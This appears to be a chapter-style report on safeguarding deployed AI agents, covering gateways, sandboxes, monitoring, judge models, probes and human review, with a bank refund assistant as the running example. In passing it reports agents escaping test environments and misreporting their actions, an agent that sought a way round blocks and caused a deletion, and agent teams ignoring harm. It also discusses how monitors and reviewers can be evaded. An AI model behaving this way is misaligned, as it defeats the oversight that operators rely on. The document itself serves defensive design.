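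Guard models built for chat also do poorly on records of what agents have done. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 existing systems on 7,369 agent runs from six test sets. Each record contained the user's request, the tool calls and their results. On unsafe runs, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 4.1 had average F1 scores of 42% and 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general-purpose model with a plain safety instruction, scored 84%. The chat guards probably scored low because their training data consisted mainly of conversations.

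Deployers therefore put other checks between an agent's decision and its effect. Some control the conversation, and others limit what the agent can reach.

### Dialogue rules in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA's *Safety for Agentic AI* recommends for deployed models, is a toolkit for writing rules about a conversation. Deployers write the rules in Colang, a small language made for this purpose. In Colang 1.0, the bank's rule on investment advice could look like this:

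```
define user ask for investment advice
  "Which of your funds should I buy?"
  "Is now a good time to sell my shares?"

define bot redirect to adviser
  "I can't recommend investments, but our advisers can help."

define flow investment advice
  user ask for investment advice
  bot redirect to adviser
```

The `define user` block lists examples of one kind of message, `define bot` sets a fixed reply, and `define flow` links the two. When a customer writes, the software finds the stored examples closest in meaning, and a language model classifies the message. If the message is a request for investment advice, the flow makes the assistant give the fixed reply word for word.

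The bank's lawyers can approve that reply in advance, which they can't do for text that a model writes on the spot. But a model still decides whether the rule applies. If it classifies "What would you do with $20,000?" as small talk, the flow never starts. A flow can also run ordinary code, such as a check on a refund. But the bank shouldn't rely on dialogue rules alone to protect a tool, because the agent might call it at a point in the conversation that no flow covers.

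### Identities and credentials

An agent needs a credential to use the bank's systems. This is usually a token, a string of characters that a system accepts as proof of who is asking and what they may do. The easiest approach is to give the agent an employee's token. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the logs will record its actions as the employee's.

A safer design gives the agent its own identity and a scoped token, which permits only certain actions on certain data. When a customer opens the chat, the bank could issue a token that expires after 15 minutes and allows the assistant only to read that customer's transactions and request refunds on their accounts. The refund system itself checks the token, so a request about another customer's account fails even if every earlier check missed it.

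An agent should have only the permissions that both it and the person it works for have. If a bank customer may transfer money but the bank's assistant may not, the assistant can't make transfers for the customer. An internal assistant might be able to search every account at the bank, but it should return results from only one branch when the clerk using it has access only to that branch. Some agents start other agents to do part of the work, and each of those should get a subset of the first agent's permissions.

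The deployer can also have a separate program hold the token and attach it to approved requests, so the agent has no token to misuse or leak. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, a supervisor controls access to credentials and checks outgoing requests. The supervisor runs completely separately from the agent (NVIDIA, 2026).

### Tool gateways and a rule for refunds

A tool gateway is a program that every tool call has to pass through. It identifies the agent making the call, checks whether that agent may use the tool, and then forwards the call, refuses it, or holds it for approval. A bank might allow its customer assistant to use two tools and an agent in its fraud department to use twelve. With a gateway, the bank can manage these permissions in one place instead of inside each application.

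DOCA Tower, NVIDIA's gateway, inspects network traffic to and from an agent and is built on Envoy, an open-source program for relaying traffic (NVIDIA, 2026). According to a summary on NVIDIA's page, it also decrypts the traffic and tests requests against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine.

A gateway can also check the details of a call. The following Python rule covers the bank's refund tool. The model supplies only a fee number, the login supplies the customer's identity, and the bank's records supply everything else.

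```python
def check_refund(fee_id, customer, ledger):
    fee = ledger.find(fee_id)
    if fee is None or fee.account not in customer.accounts:
        return "refuse"
    if fee.kind != "overdraft" or fee.refunded:
        return "refuse"
    if fee.amount > 40 or ledger.refunds_this_year(customer) >= 1:
        return "escalate"
    return "allow"
```

Suppose the model generates `refund_fee("F-1041")` for Tuesday's $35 overdraft fee. The call passes every test, so the function returns `allow` and the gateway forwards it.

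The call `refund_fee("F-7730")` fails the ownership test because the fee came from someone else's account. The gateway refuses the call whether the customer mistyped the number, the model garbled it, or an attacker planted it in a payment reference.

The call `refund_fee("F-1058")` would refund a $60 fee on the customer's own account. It passes the ownership test, but the amount exceeds the ceiling, so the function returns `escalate` and the gateway holds the call until an employee decides. The gateway should store the exact call that the employee reviews, so that the agent can't change the fee number after approval.

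The bank can test this rule thoroughly because it rejects any fee over $40, whatever the customer or the model has written. But even a short rule can contain a mistake. If the model sends two refund calls at once, both may pass before the refund count goes up. To prevent this, the bank has to make the check and the refund a single step in its database.

The rule also can't check what the customer wanted. If a customer only asks why the bank charged the fee and the model refunds it, the rule allows the call. The customer has used up the year's refund without asking for it.

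### Isolated runtimes

A gateway is useful only if the agent can't go around it. The bank's assistant can only generate text and calls to its two tools. But a coding agent can usually run commands on a computer, so it can read files and open its own network connections. It needs an isolated runtime, an environment that limits what its programs can reach.

OpenShell runs an agent inside a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer, under a policy the deployer writes in YAML. NVIDIA's documentation divides the policy into four layers.

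| Layer | What it does | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Blocks reading and writing outside allowed folders | No |
| Network | Blocks connections to unapproved destinations | Yes |
| Processes | Blocks attempts to gain administrator rights and dangerous requests to the operating system | No |
| Inference | Redirects requests for a model to approved servers | Yes |

OpenShell enforces the file limits with Landlock and the process limits with seccomp, both security features of the Linux operating system. If the model generates a command to read a token outside the allowed folders, the operating system blocks it, regardless of the instruction that led to the command. Existing products such as Claude Code and Codex can run inside OpenShell without modification, according to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*. The software logs every connection it allows or denies, along with the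 destination, the program that made the request and the reason for the decision.

At PocketOS, the file layer could have kept the powerful token out of the agent's reach, and the network layer could have blocked the interface of Railway, the company's cloud provider. But if the agent had needed that interface for its work, the policy would have had to allow it. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell can also filter requests by method and path, which helps when a service uses different ones for reading and deleting. Many services accept every command at one address and by one method, so the filter can't distinguish reads from deletions there, but a token with narrower permissions can still allow reads and block deletions.

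Developers can approve extra network access while the agent works. This keeps the work moving, but after many small approvals the agent may have far more access than anyone would have granted at the start. OpenShell's policy prover could limit this. It uses formal verification, a mathematical check that covers every request a policy could allow, to determine whether the permissions stay within a ceiling set by the organisation. For example, the bank could set a ceiling that bars customer-facing agents from contacting outside addresses. The prover should then reject a policy with a wildcard that allows an outside address.

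According to Abinaya (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners*, OpenShell checks before the agent starts that the policy matches the operator's intent. Comparing the policy with a permission ceiling is a narrower check, because it can't reveal that the ceiling is too high or that the agent has permission for something harmful below it. The bank would also want to repeat the check after every live change.

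### NVIDIA's agent safety platform

On 28 September 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which pairs OpenShell's controls with monitoring in hardware (Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). NVIDIA (2026) cited recent incidents at AI developers in which agents had broken out of their test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits. Some had also misreported what they did. NVIDIA compares its approach to that of web browsers, which became safer when they isolated each page in its own tab instead of trusting its code.

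The hardware part, NVIDIA Sentry, runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. An agent that took over the server's operating system could switch off any monitoring software running there, but it would have no access to BlueField. In NVIDIA's design, the server's only path to the model runs through BlueField. Cutting that path should stop the agent, because it can't generate another tool call without the model, though anything it has already started may still finish.

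OpenShell has a permissive open-source licence, and NVIDIA says the platform also works with other companies' hardware. More than 100 organisations backed the launch.

Abinaya's report covers the platform's design and contains no test results. The figures NVIDIA gave in October concern speed and capacity. NVIDIA says that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds, and that running it on BlueField-4 can let a system support up to 20% more agents (Pogorelec, 2026, *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*). NVIDIA also cites a measurement by the cloud company CoreWeave, in which sandboxes started more than three times faster on NVIDIA's processor than on a leading conventional one.

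These figures don't include the share of harmful actions the platform stops or the share of legitimate tasks it interrupts. A bank would need both to decide whether the platform is worth buying. Stopping an agent within milliseconds would have been fast enough for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. But the agent sent a valid request with a valid token, so Sentry would have needed a rule that identified the request as harmful.

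In December, NVIDIA named IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow and other companies as adopters of OpenShell. Two large banks, BBVA and Santander, are exploring the wider design, according to Pogorelec. This is evidence of interest, and if any of these companies publish their results, those results may include the missing measurements.

### Checking conduct against written criteria

Fixed rules work well for amounts, accounts and network addresses. They are predictable, but they cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Much of the bank's policy can't be reduced to such rules. For example, a person or a model has to interpret the conversation to decide whether the customer asked for a refund.

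An AI agent can be subject to a great many rules. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) estimates that New York City's chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. Putting them all in a system prompt works badly. In one earlier study the paper cites, models followed more than 90% of instructions when given one, but less than 60% when given six.

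A November 2026 paper presents the VFM, a small model that checks an agent's proposed reply or tool call against a long list of yes-or-no questions. For each question, it returns one of three verdicts: the agent met the criterion, the agent violated it, or the criterion doesn't apply. The third verdict also covers cases where the record contains too little information to decide.

An ordinary judge model would need either a separate call for each question or a single answer that got longer with each question added. The VFM processes the conversation once and then evaluates the questions in parallel. Its design prevents the questions from influencing one another, so the bank could add a rule without changing the verdicts on existing rules. On one high-end graphics processor, the 4-billion-parameter version checked 1,000 questions against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in 1.81 seconds.

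Pitis and colleagues trained the VFM on 394,000 examples that other models had labelled, then fine-tuned it separately for each test. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter version.

| Test | VFM | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invented conversations, rules from three regulations used in fine-tuning | 88.8% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 83.9% |
| Invented conversations, rules from two other regulations | 77.7% accuracy | GPT-5.4: 75.5% |
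| 50 real phone calls about insurance benefits | 86.5% accuracy | Always answering "yes": 47.5% |
| 543 dialogues, each with about 14 rules | 88.5% F1 | Gemma 4 26B: 92.2% |

GPT-5.4 had no fine-tuning and used little reasoning, so the first two rows show that a small specialised model can compete with a large general one, but not that it is better at the task. Without fine-tuning, the VFM did about as well on the insurance calls as a program that always answers "yes". The broad training on 394,000 examples didn't help on those calls, since a model with only the fine-tuning scored 87.0%.

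The system's main weakness showed up in the insurance calls, where even the best fine-tuned version approved about 20% of the real violations. It usually did so with high confidence, so the bank couldn't catch most of these misses by sending uncertain cases to a larger model or a person. Pitis and colleagues recommend the VFM for monitoring and escalation, but advise against relying on it alone to enforce rules. They have not tested it against agents trained to get past it.

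The VFM seems more useful for finding the relevant rule. In the test with 543 dialogues, it ranked the violated rule first in 97.6% of the dialogues that contained a violation, and among the top three in all of them. When the researchers gave only the top three rules to Gemma 4 26B, the combined system reached an F1 score of 94.6%. This fits the earlier finding in SafePyramid that gpt-oss-safeguard handles exceptions much better when it judges one rule at a time.

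The wording of the questions also matters. Another model rewrote the original rules as simple questions, with about three questions for every two rules. When Gemma judged the full list in this form, its score fell from 92.2% to 80.7%. A company that converts its policy into a checklist has to test the checklist as well as the model.

Longer lists also produce more false alarms. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 criteria and wrongly reports each one as violated in one case out of a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 63% of good replies will have at least one false violation. The bank could use such a list to decide which conversations staff should read, but it couldn't block every reply with a reported violation.

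RePolicy, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, receives the record of an agent's run and short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of up to five, and then labels the run safe or unsafe. Its average F1 score was 88%, compared with 58% for the same model before training. Most of the gain came from training on more than 20,000 synthetic agent runs; a version trained without policy selection still scored 86%.

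One of the six test sets contained only unsafe runs, so it couldn't reveal false alarms. All the tests used complete runs, but to prevent harm, the bank would have to apply the model to the unfinished run before each tool call, with less evidence.

Fixed rules and model-based checks can work together if the fixed rule sets the limit on refunds and the model can refuse or escalate a call within that limit but never approve one outside it. If the model misses a violation, the bank is no worse off than with the fixed rule alone, and if it raises a false alarm, the customer is delayed.

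### Teams of agents

Some applications divide a job among several agents with different roles. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) tested whether such teams behave as safely as a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to choose between them.

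In one version of the experiment, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two less capable models.

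More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance attracting readers against limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

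Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. The single agent's advantage on the sepsis task averaged 24 points across all the models, but shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

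This is good evidence, but the model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels. It did have to quote the transcript for every behaviour it recorded. The explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Naming one agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and authority to change any file, helped more. Having the project manager write a safety specification for the whole team improved results on the sepsis task modestly and inconsistently. The specification didn't make agents test the program more often, so it probably made them more cautious within their own parts. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable approach. It raised the team's sepsis detection by about 32 points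 on average, but with Opus 4.6 it only partly closed the gap on the news recommender.

The researchers also tested the idea on business proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics scores above the single agent's. All these results come from Anthropic's models and from tasks with deliberately conflicting goals, so the gaps could be smaller with other models or in ordinary work.

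The result complicates the usual advice to give each agent as few permissions as possible. All eight coding agents could already edit the shared files, so their assigned roles restricted them more than any technical limit did. If a company also enforces those roles through permissions, no agent may be able to repair a fault that spans several roles. The company should give the safety lead access to the whole project but keep the limits on actions that affect anything outside it, such as payments or changes to live data.

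### What the limits cost

Limits on agents also block legitimate work, and a blocked agent may look for another way to finish the task, as PocketOS's agent did. According to Abinaya, NVIDIA lists policy restrictions as a cause of "agent drift", its term for an agent moving away from the operator's instructions. A refusal should therefore include the reason and a permitted next step. When the bank's gateway holds the $60 refund, it could return a message instructing the assistant to tell the customer that staff will reply within a day.

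Rules also go out of date. If the bank raises its overdraft fee from $35 to $42, every refund will exceed the $40 ceiling and go to staff, who may start approving them without looking. The bank will notice this quickly because the queue grows, but a rule that has become too loose is harder to notice. Suppose a developer adds a tool, `waive_fee`, which does the same job as `refund_fee` but has no ceiling. If the gateway blocks unlisted tools, somebody has to approve the new one and may notice the missing ceiling. Otherwise, the assistant can waive a fee of any size, and no refusal will appear in the log. Each rule needs an owner and a set of test calls that the bank runs whenever its tools or prices change.

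The safety software itself can have vulnerabilities, and it often has more access than the agents it controls. A gateway that decrypts traffic and holds tokens for fifty agents is a more valuable target than any one of them. Someone who can edit the network policy can open a route out for every agent that uses it. A flaw in the operating system beneath a sandbox could let an agent escape. Sentry's separate hardware reduces that risk, but it also gives the bank another system to update. Updates can also stop, as they did for the open-source tool LLM Guard in July 2026. A company that still depends on such a tool has to fix new flaws itself or replace it.

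Deployers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. If the bank's gateway goes down and the assistant can still reach the refund system directly, an attacker can remove the $40 ceiling by crashing the gateway. If all tool calls stop instead, one software fault takes the service away from every customer. The bank could block refunds until the gateway recovers but let the assistant keep answering general questions about fees, which don't require account access.

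## Logging, monitoring and human review of live systems

The bank's refund rule will approve a $35 refund that the customer never asked for, and its guard model will let some investment advice through. The bank will learn of these failures only if the application records its conversations and a person or program checks the records.

### What a trace contains

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one step, such as a call to the model, with its start time, duration and the larger step it belongs to. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives standard names to the steps in AI applications, such as `chat` for a call to a model and `execute_tool` for a tool call, and to the details of each step. A company that uses these names can change its tracing tool without rewriting the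 code that records the data. Ready-made libraries create many of the spans automatically, and developers add the rest by hand.

This is what a trace of the $35 refund might look like, slightly simplified:

```
invoke_agent bank-assistant       conversation conv_5821           3.0 s
  retrieval fee-pages             document fees-2026, score 0.93   0.2 s
  execute_tool get_transactions   14 transactions                  0.1 s
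  chat bank-model                 2,140 tokens in, 22 out          0.9 s
  check_refund                    allow                            0.0 s
  execute_tool refund_fee         fee F-1041, refunded $35         0.3 s
  chat bank-model                 2,210 tokens in, 48 out          1.4 s
    evaluation.result             fee_matches_page: fail
                                  "Reply gives the fee as $30, not $35"
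```

The refund was correct, but the reply misquoted the fee. The bank chose its own name, `check_refund`, because the standard list of operations has no name for a permission check. The last entry is the verdict of a judge model that read the trace the next day. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a standard format for such verdicts, with a score or label plus an explanation, and links each verdict to the step it grades.

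A span for a model call can also record both the model the application requested and the one that generated the response. The two may differ when the application requests a general name such as "gpt-4" and the provider uses a specific dated version. If the bank's assistant suddenly starts behaving differently, the second field may show that the provider had just switched versions.

By default, OpenTelemetry's libraries should not record the system prompt, the messages or the details of tool calls, which are often long and may be sensitive. Under those defaults, the trace above would show that `refund_fee` ran but not which fee it refunded, and the judge would have no reply to grade. The bank therefore has to turn on content recording and protect what it records.

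The format is also unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. Field names may still change, and an alert that depends on an old name could stop working without anyone noticing.

### From a trace to a correction

Langfuse is an open-source tool for storing and scoring traces. Companies can run it on their own servers for free, according to ClickHouse, the database company whose software powers Langfuse's hosted version. Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic* describes how to score live conversations. The deployer writes an evaluator, tries it on past traces, and attaches it to a rule that selects new traces to score.

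A rule consists of filters and a sampling rate. The bank might score every conversation in which the assistant used the refund tool and 5% of the others. Langfuse shows how many records matched the rule over the past week and estimates what the judge model will cost, so the bank can lower the rate. An evaluator can also be ordinary code. A short program that checks whether every dollar amount in a reply appears on the fee page costs almost nothing to run, so the bank can run it on every conversation and use the judge model only for checks that depend on meaning.

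Langfuse's *Evaluation workflow* recommends grading a single step where possible, such as one search or one tool call. A failing verdict on a whole conversation doesn't show staff which step went wrong. The judge also makes mistakes, so the bank has to check its verdicts against staff labels, as it did for the judge in its tests.

The bank can set an alert for when the scores get worse, but it has to allow for chance. Suppose the judge scores 500 random conversations a day and normally fails 2% of them, or about ten. An alert set at 20 failures a day will go off by chance only about once a year. If the failure rate doubles, the alert will go off on about half of all days, so the bank will probably notice within two or three days. A rise from 2% to 2.5% could easily go unnoticed for weeks, so the bank should compare monthly totals as well.

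Staff have to read some of the failed traces to find out what caused an alert. Customers may have started asking about a new product, or a different version of the judge may be stricter than the old one. Langfuse can put the traces in a queue for staff to review.

The right correction depends on which step went wrong. If the search returned last year's fee page, the bank has to remove the page, and rewriting the system prompt won't help. If the page was right but the reply was wrong, a better prompt might fix it, or the bank may need a stricter check on replies. If two reviewers can't agree on whether a reply counts as investment advice, the policy is unclear and its owner has to decide. The bank would retrain the model only if these other fixes didn't work.

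Whatever the bank changes, it should add the failed conversation to its test set, rerun the tests, and write an evaluator for that kind of failure.

### What 1,000 clean conversations can show

Suppose staff read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from the past month and find no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

If staff read a random sample of 1,000 conversations and find no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a bank with a million conversations a month would have about 3,000 violations, and a sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time. The true number could also be zero. To bring the upper bound down to 0.01%, or 100 violations a month, staff would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding a violation.

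The calculation also assumes that the readers notice every violation. If they notice only 80%, the upper bound rises to about 0.37%.

Reading random conversations is therefore a slow way to find rare failures, though it's the simplest way to estimate how common they are. To find failures, staff should read the conversations most likely to contain them, such as those with low judge scores or customer complaints. The bank has to keep these conversations separate from the random sample when it reports a failure rate, because including them would make the assistant look much worse than it is.

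### Why block rates are not error rates

Dashboards often display the share of messages that a guardrail blocked, because software can count blocks without anyone reading a conversation. That share is a poor guide to how well the guardrail works. The first row of this table uses the earlier example of a million messages, 1,000 of which violate the policy, and a guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Each other row changes one thing.

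| | Messages blocked | Share blocked | Violations missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | 10,940 | 1.09% | 50 |
| Detection rate falls by half | 10,465 | 1.05% | 525 |
| False-positive rate doubles | 20,930 | 2.09% | 50 |
| Number of violations doubles | 11,880 | 1.19% | 100 |

In the second row, the guard misses more than ten times as many violations as before, yet the block rate barely changes. In the third, the block rate nearly doubles, and all the additional blocks fall on legitimate customers, though an operator could mistake the increase for a wave of attacks.

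Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a classifier checks each tool call instead of the user approving it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that at the software company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't establish either claim, because it doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

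### Iris Content Guard

A company with millions of logged conversations needs a cheap way to decide which ones people should read. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection released an open-weight classifier for this job. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores each customer request or assistant reply between 0 and 1 on each of 14 categories of harm. The model learned the categories in training, so it doesn't have to process a written policy each time, and it generates no text.

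Reflection built it from one of its own language models, which had 32 layers. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to the output of each layer and found that violations were easier to detect at layer 18 than at the last layer. They removed the layers above layer 18, along with half of the specialised sub-networks in most of the remaining layers. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token, and it runs on one high-end graphics processor. They then trained it on about 60,000 examples labelled by a panel of language models and 107,000 scored by a larger classifier. In a check, the panel agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of replies.

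In the main test, Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven open models on 3,195 requests and 4,338 replies, all in English. They measured each model's F1 score at its normal setting. They also set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe items, and counted how many harmful ones it still caught.

| Model | F1, requests | F1, replies | Harmful requests caught at 5% limit | Harmful replies caught at 5% limit | Computation per item |
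|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% | 1× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% | 46.6% | 31.0% | 5.3× |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 81.3% | 51.2% | 48.3% | 10.0× |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 78.6% | 66.1% | 39.5% | 14.2× |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 78.4% | 73.9% | 43.2% | 66.3% | 2.8× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 35.4% | 3.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% | 62.3% | 31.0% | 3.2× |
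| Shieldstral | 73.5% | 71.0% | 40.4% | 65.7% | 2.0× |

DeepSeek nearly matched Iris on requests by F1 score but fell far behind under the 5% limit. Models that reason before giving a verdict usually produce scores near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms. The table shows the reasoning models at their highest effort. At lower effort, Qwen3.8-27B did better under the limit, catching 70.6% of harmful requests and 57.2% of harmful replies. Iris still led, but by 8 points on requests instead of 12.

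Iris also had an advantage on this test because Reflection wrote both the test and the policy behind it. Iris had learned that policy in training, while most of the other models first saw it in a prompt. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged 81.6% and Shieldstral 81.9%. When Reflection kept only the items whose labels fit its policy, Iris's average rose to 94.1%, about level with the best general-purpose models. The evidence that Iris costs less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

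For the bank, a 5% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking messages, but it may be acceptable for choosing which messages staff should read. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests fall into one of the 14 categories, and Iris performs as it did in the test. It would flag 786 violations and 49,950 safe requests, so about one flagged request in 65 would be a real violation, compared with one in 1,000 in a random sample. Reading all the flagged requests at a minute each would take about 850 hours, so staff would start with the highest scores and stop when they ran out of time.

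The 14 categories include fraud, privacy and self-harm, but not investment advice or misquoted fees, so the bank would still need its own judge for those. Reflection has not tested Iris on other languages or on agents' tool calls.

### Reading a model's activations

A deployer that uses a model on the developer's servers can usually monitor only text. One that hosts an open-weight model can also read its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Cao and colleagues used to study weakened refusals, can check these activations for signs of a violation. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

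Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, built a system for this in 2025 and describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The system reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that runs alongside the main one, so it works whether or not Rakuten can see inside the main model.

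A program called a sparse autoencoder first converts the activations from a middle layer into 32,768 features, of which only a few are active at a time. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. A classifier then uses the features to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire trained the classifier entirely on synthetic messages, because using real customers' details would have undermined the privacy it was meant to protect.

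The classifier reached an F1 score of 96%. When Goodfire asked the same Llama model to find the personal data, the model scored 51%, so the activations contained much more information than the model's answers did. Larger models could do the task about as well from a prompt, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much as the classifier and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much.

Those comparisons leave out the strongest competitor, DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to do the same job from the text alone. It matched the activation-based system at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it on a looser measure. In favor of activations, Goodfire argues that once the system is running, adding a detector for something else takes little training and doesn't affect the existing detectors. All the published figures come from tests before Rakuten deployed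 the system, so they don't measure how much personal data it misses in use.

Developers do the same with their own closed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini, and that pairing them with a prompted classifier gives high accuracy with little compute. In a separate study, Anthropic cut the compute used for monitoring more than tenfold, with little loss of performance, by using a lightweight classifier such as a probe as the first stage. The attackers in that study didn't know about the probes, but an attacker who can download the bank's model could train a similar probe and practise evading it.

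Many monitoring systems also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this reasoning is becoming a less reliable sign of what the model is doing.

### How carefully people review requests

Judges and probes often find a problem after it has happened. If the bank can't undo an action, a person may have to approve it first, as staff do for refunds over $40. Most of the evidence on how carefully people review actions before approving them comes from people using coding agents.

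Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

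Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let the other 110 through.

The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have differed from the others in ways other than tiredness. Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked. Even so, these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain the gap between 14% and 89%.

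Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

Other studies suggest that people skip reviews for ordinary reasons, such as fatigue and too many requests. In the survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering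 hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the request what approving it would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions.

A supervisor may not be able to spot a tired reviewer from their written comments. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found signs of habituation in how often people approved AI-written code but no matching decline in the language of their reviews.

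### Designing reviews that people can do well

Sending more requests to a human reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second can do worse because the reviewer stops reading them.

Filtering the requests that staff review can stop more fraud if the filter finds most of the fraudulent ones and staff read more carefully when they have less to read. Suppose that 10 of a bank's 500 daily refund requests are fraudulent. If staff review all 500 and catch 30% of the fraudulent ones, they stop three. If a filter sends them only the 20 most suspicious requests, eight of which are fraudulent, and they catch 80% of those, they stop about six. These numbers are invented, and a bank would have to measure its own.

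*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes. It distinguishes three kinds: approving each decision, watching a system and stepping in when something looks wrong, and setting goals and reviewing overall results. At the bank, staff might approve individual refunds over $40, respond to alerts about smaller ones, and review the monthly totals.

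People seem to pay more attention to some approval requests than to others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of the difference must be because a plan gives people more to disagree with. And as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details. An employee might approve a plan to refund Tuesday's fee without knowing that the agent will later send the wrong fee number.

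The request should therefore describe the effect of the action. "Refund $60 to this customer, $20 over the limit, first refund this year" gives the bank's employee the facts they need to decide, while `refund_fee("F-1058")` gives them very little. Ordinary code can fill in the facts from the bank's records.

The bank can also test its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests adding known bad requests to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 45 of 60 planted requests, the bank could estimate their detection rate at 75%, plus or minus 11 points. The bank should make sure that approving a planted request has no real effect, and compare detection rates on busy and quiet days. The framework also recommends monitoring how long requests wait, pausing less important agents when the queue gets too long, and leaving some decisions entirely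 to people so that they keep their skills.

Attackers can exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Someone could send the bank 300 genuine refund requests, each for slightly too much, before sending a fraudulent one. Limiting the number of requests per customer would help more against this than telling staff to concentrate.

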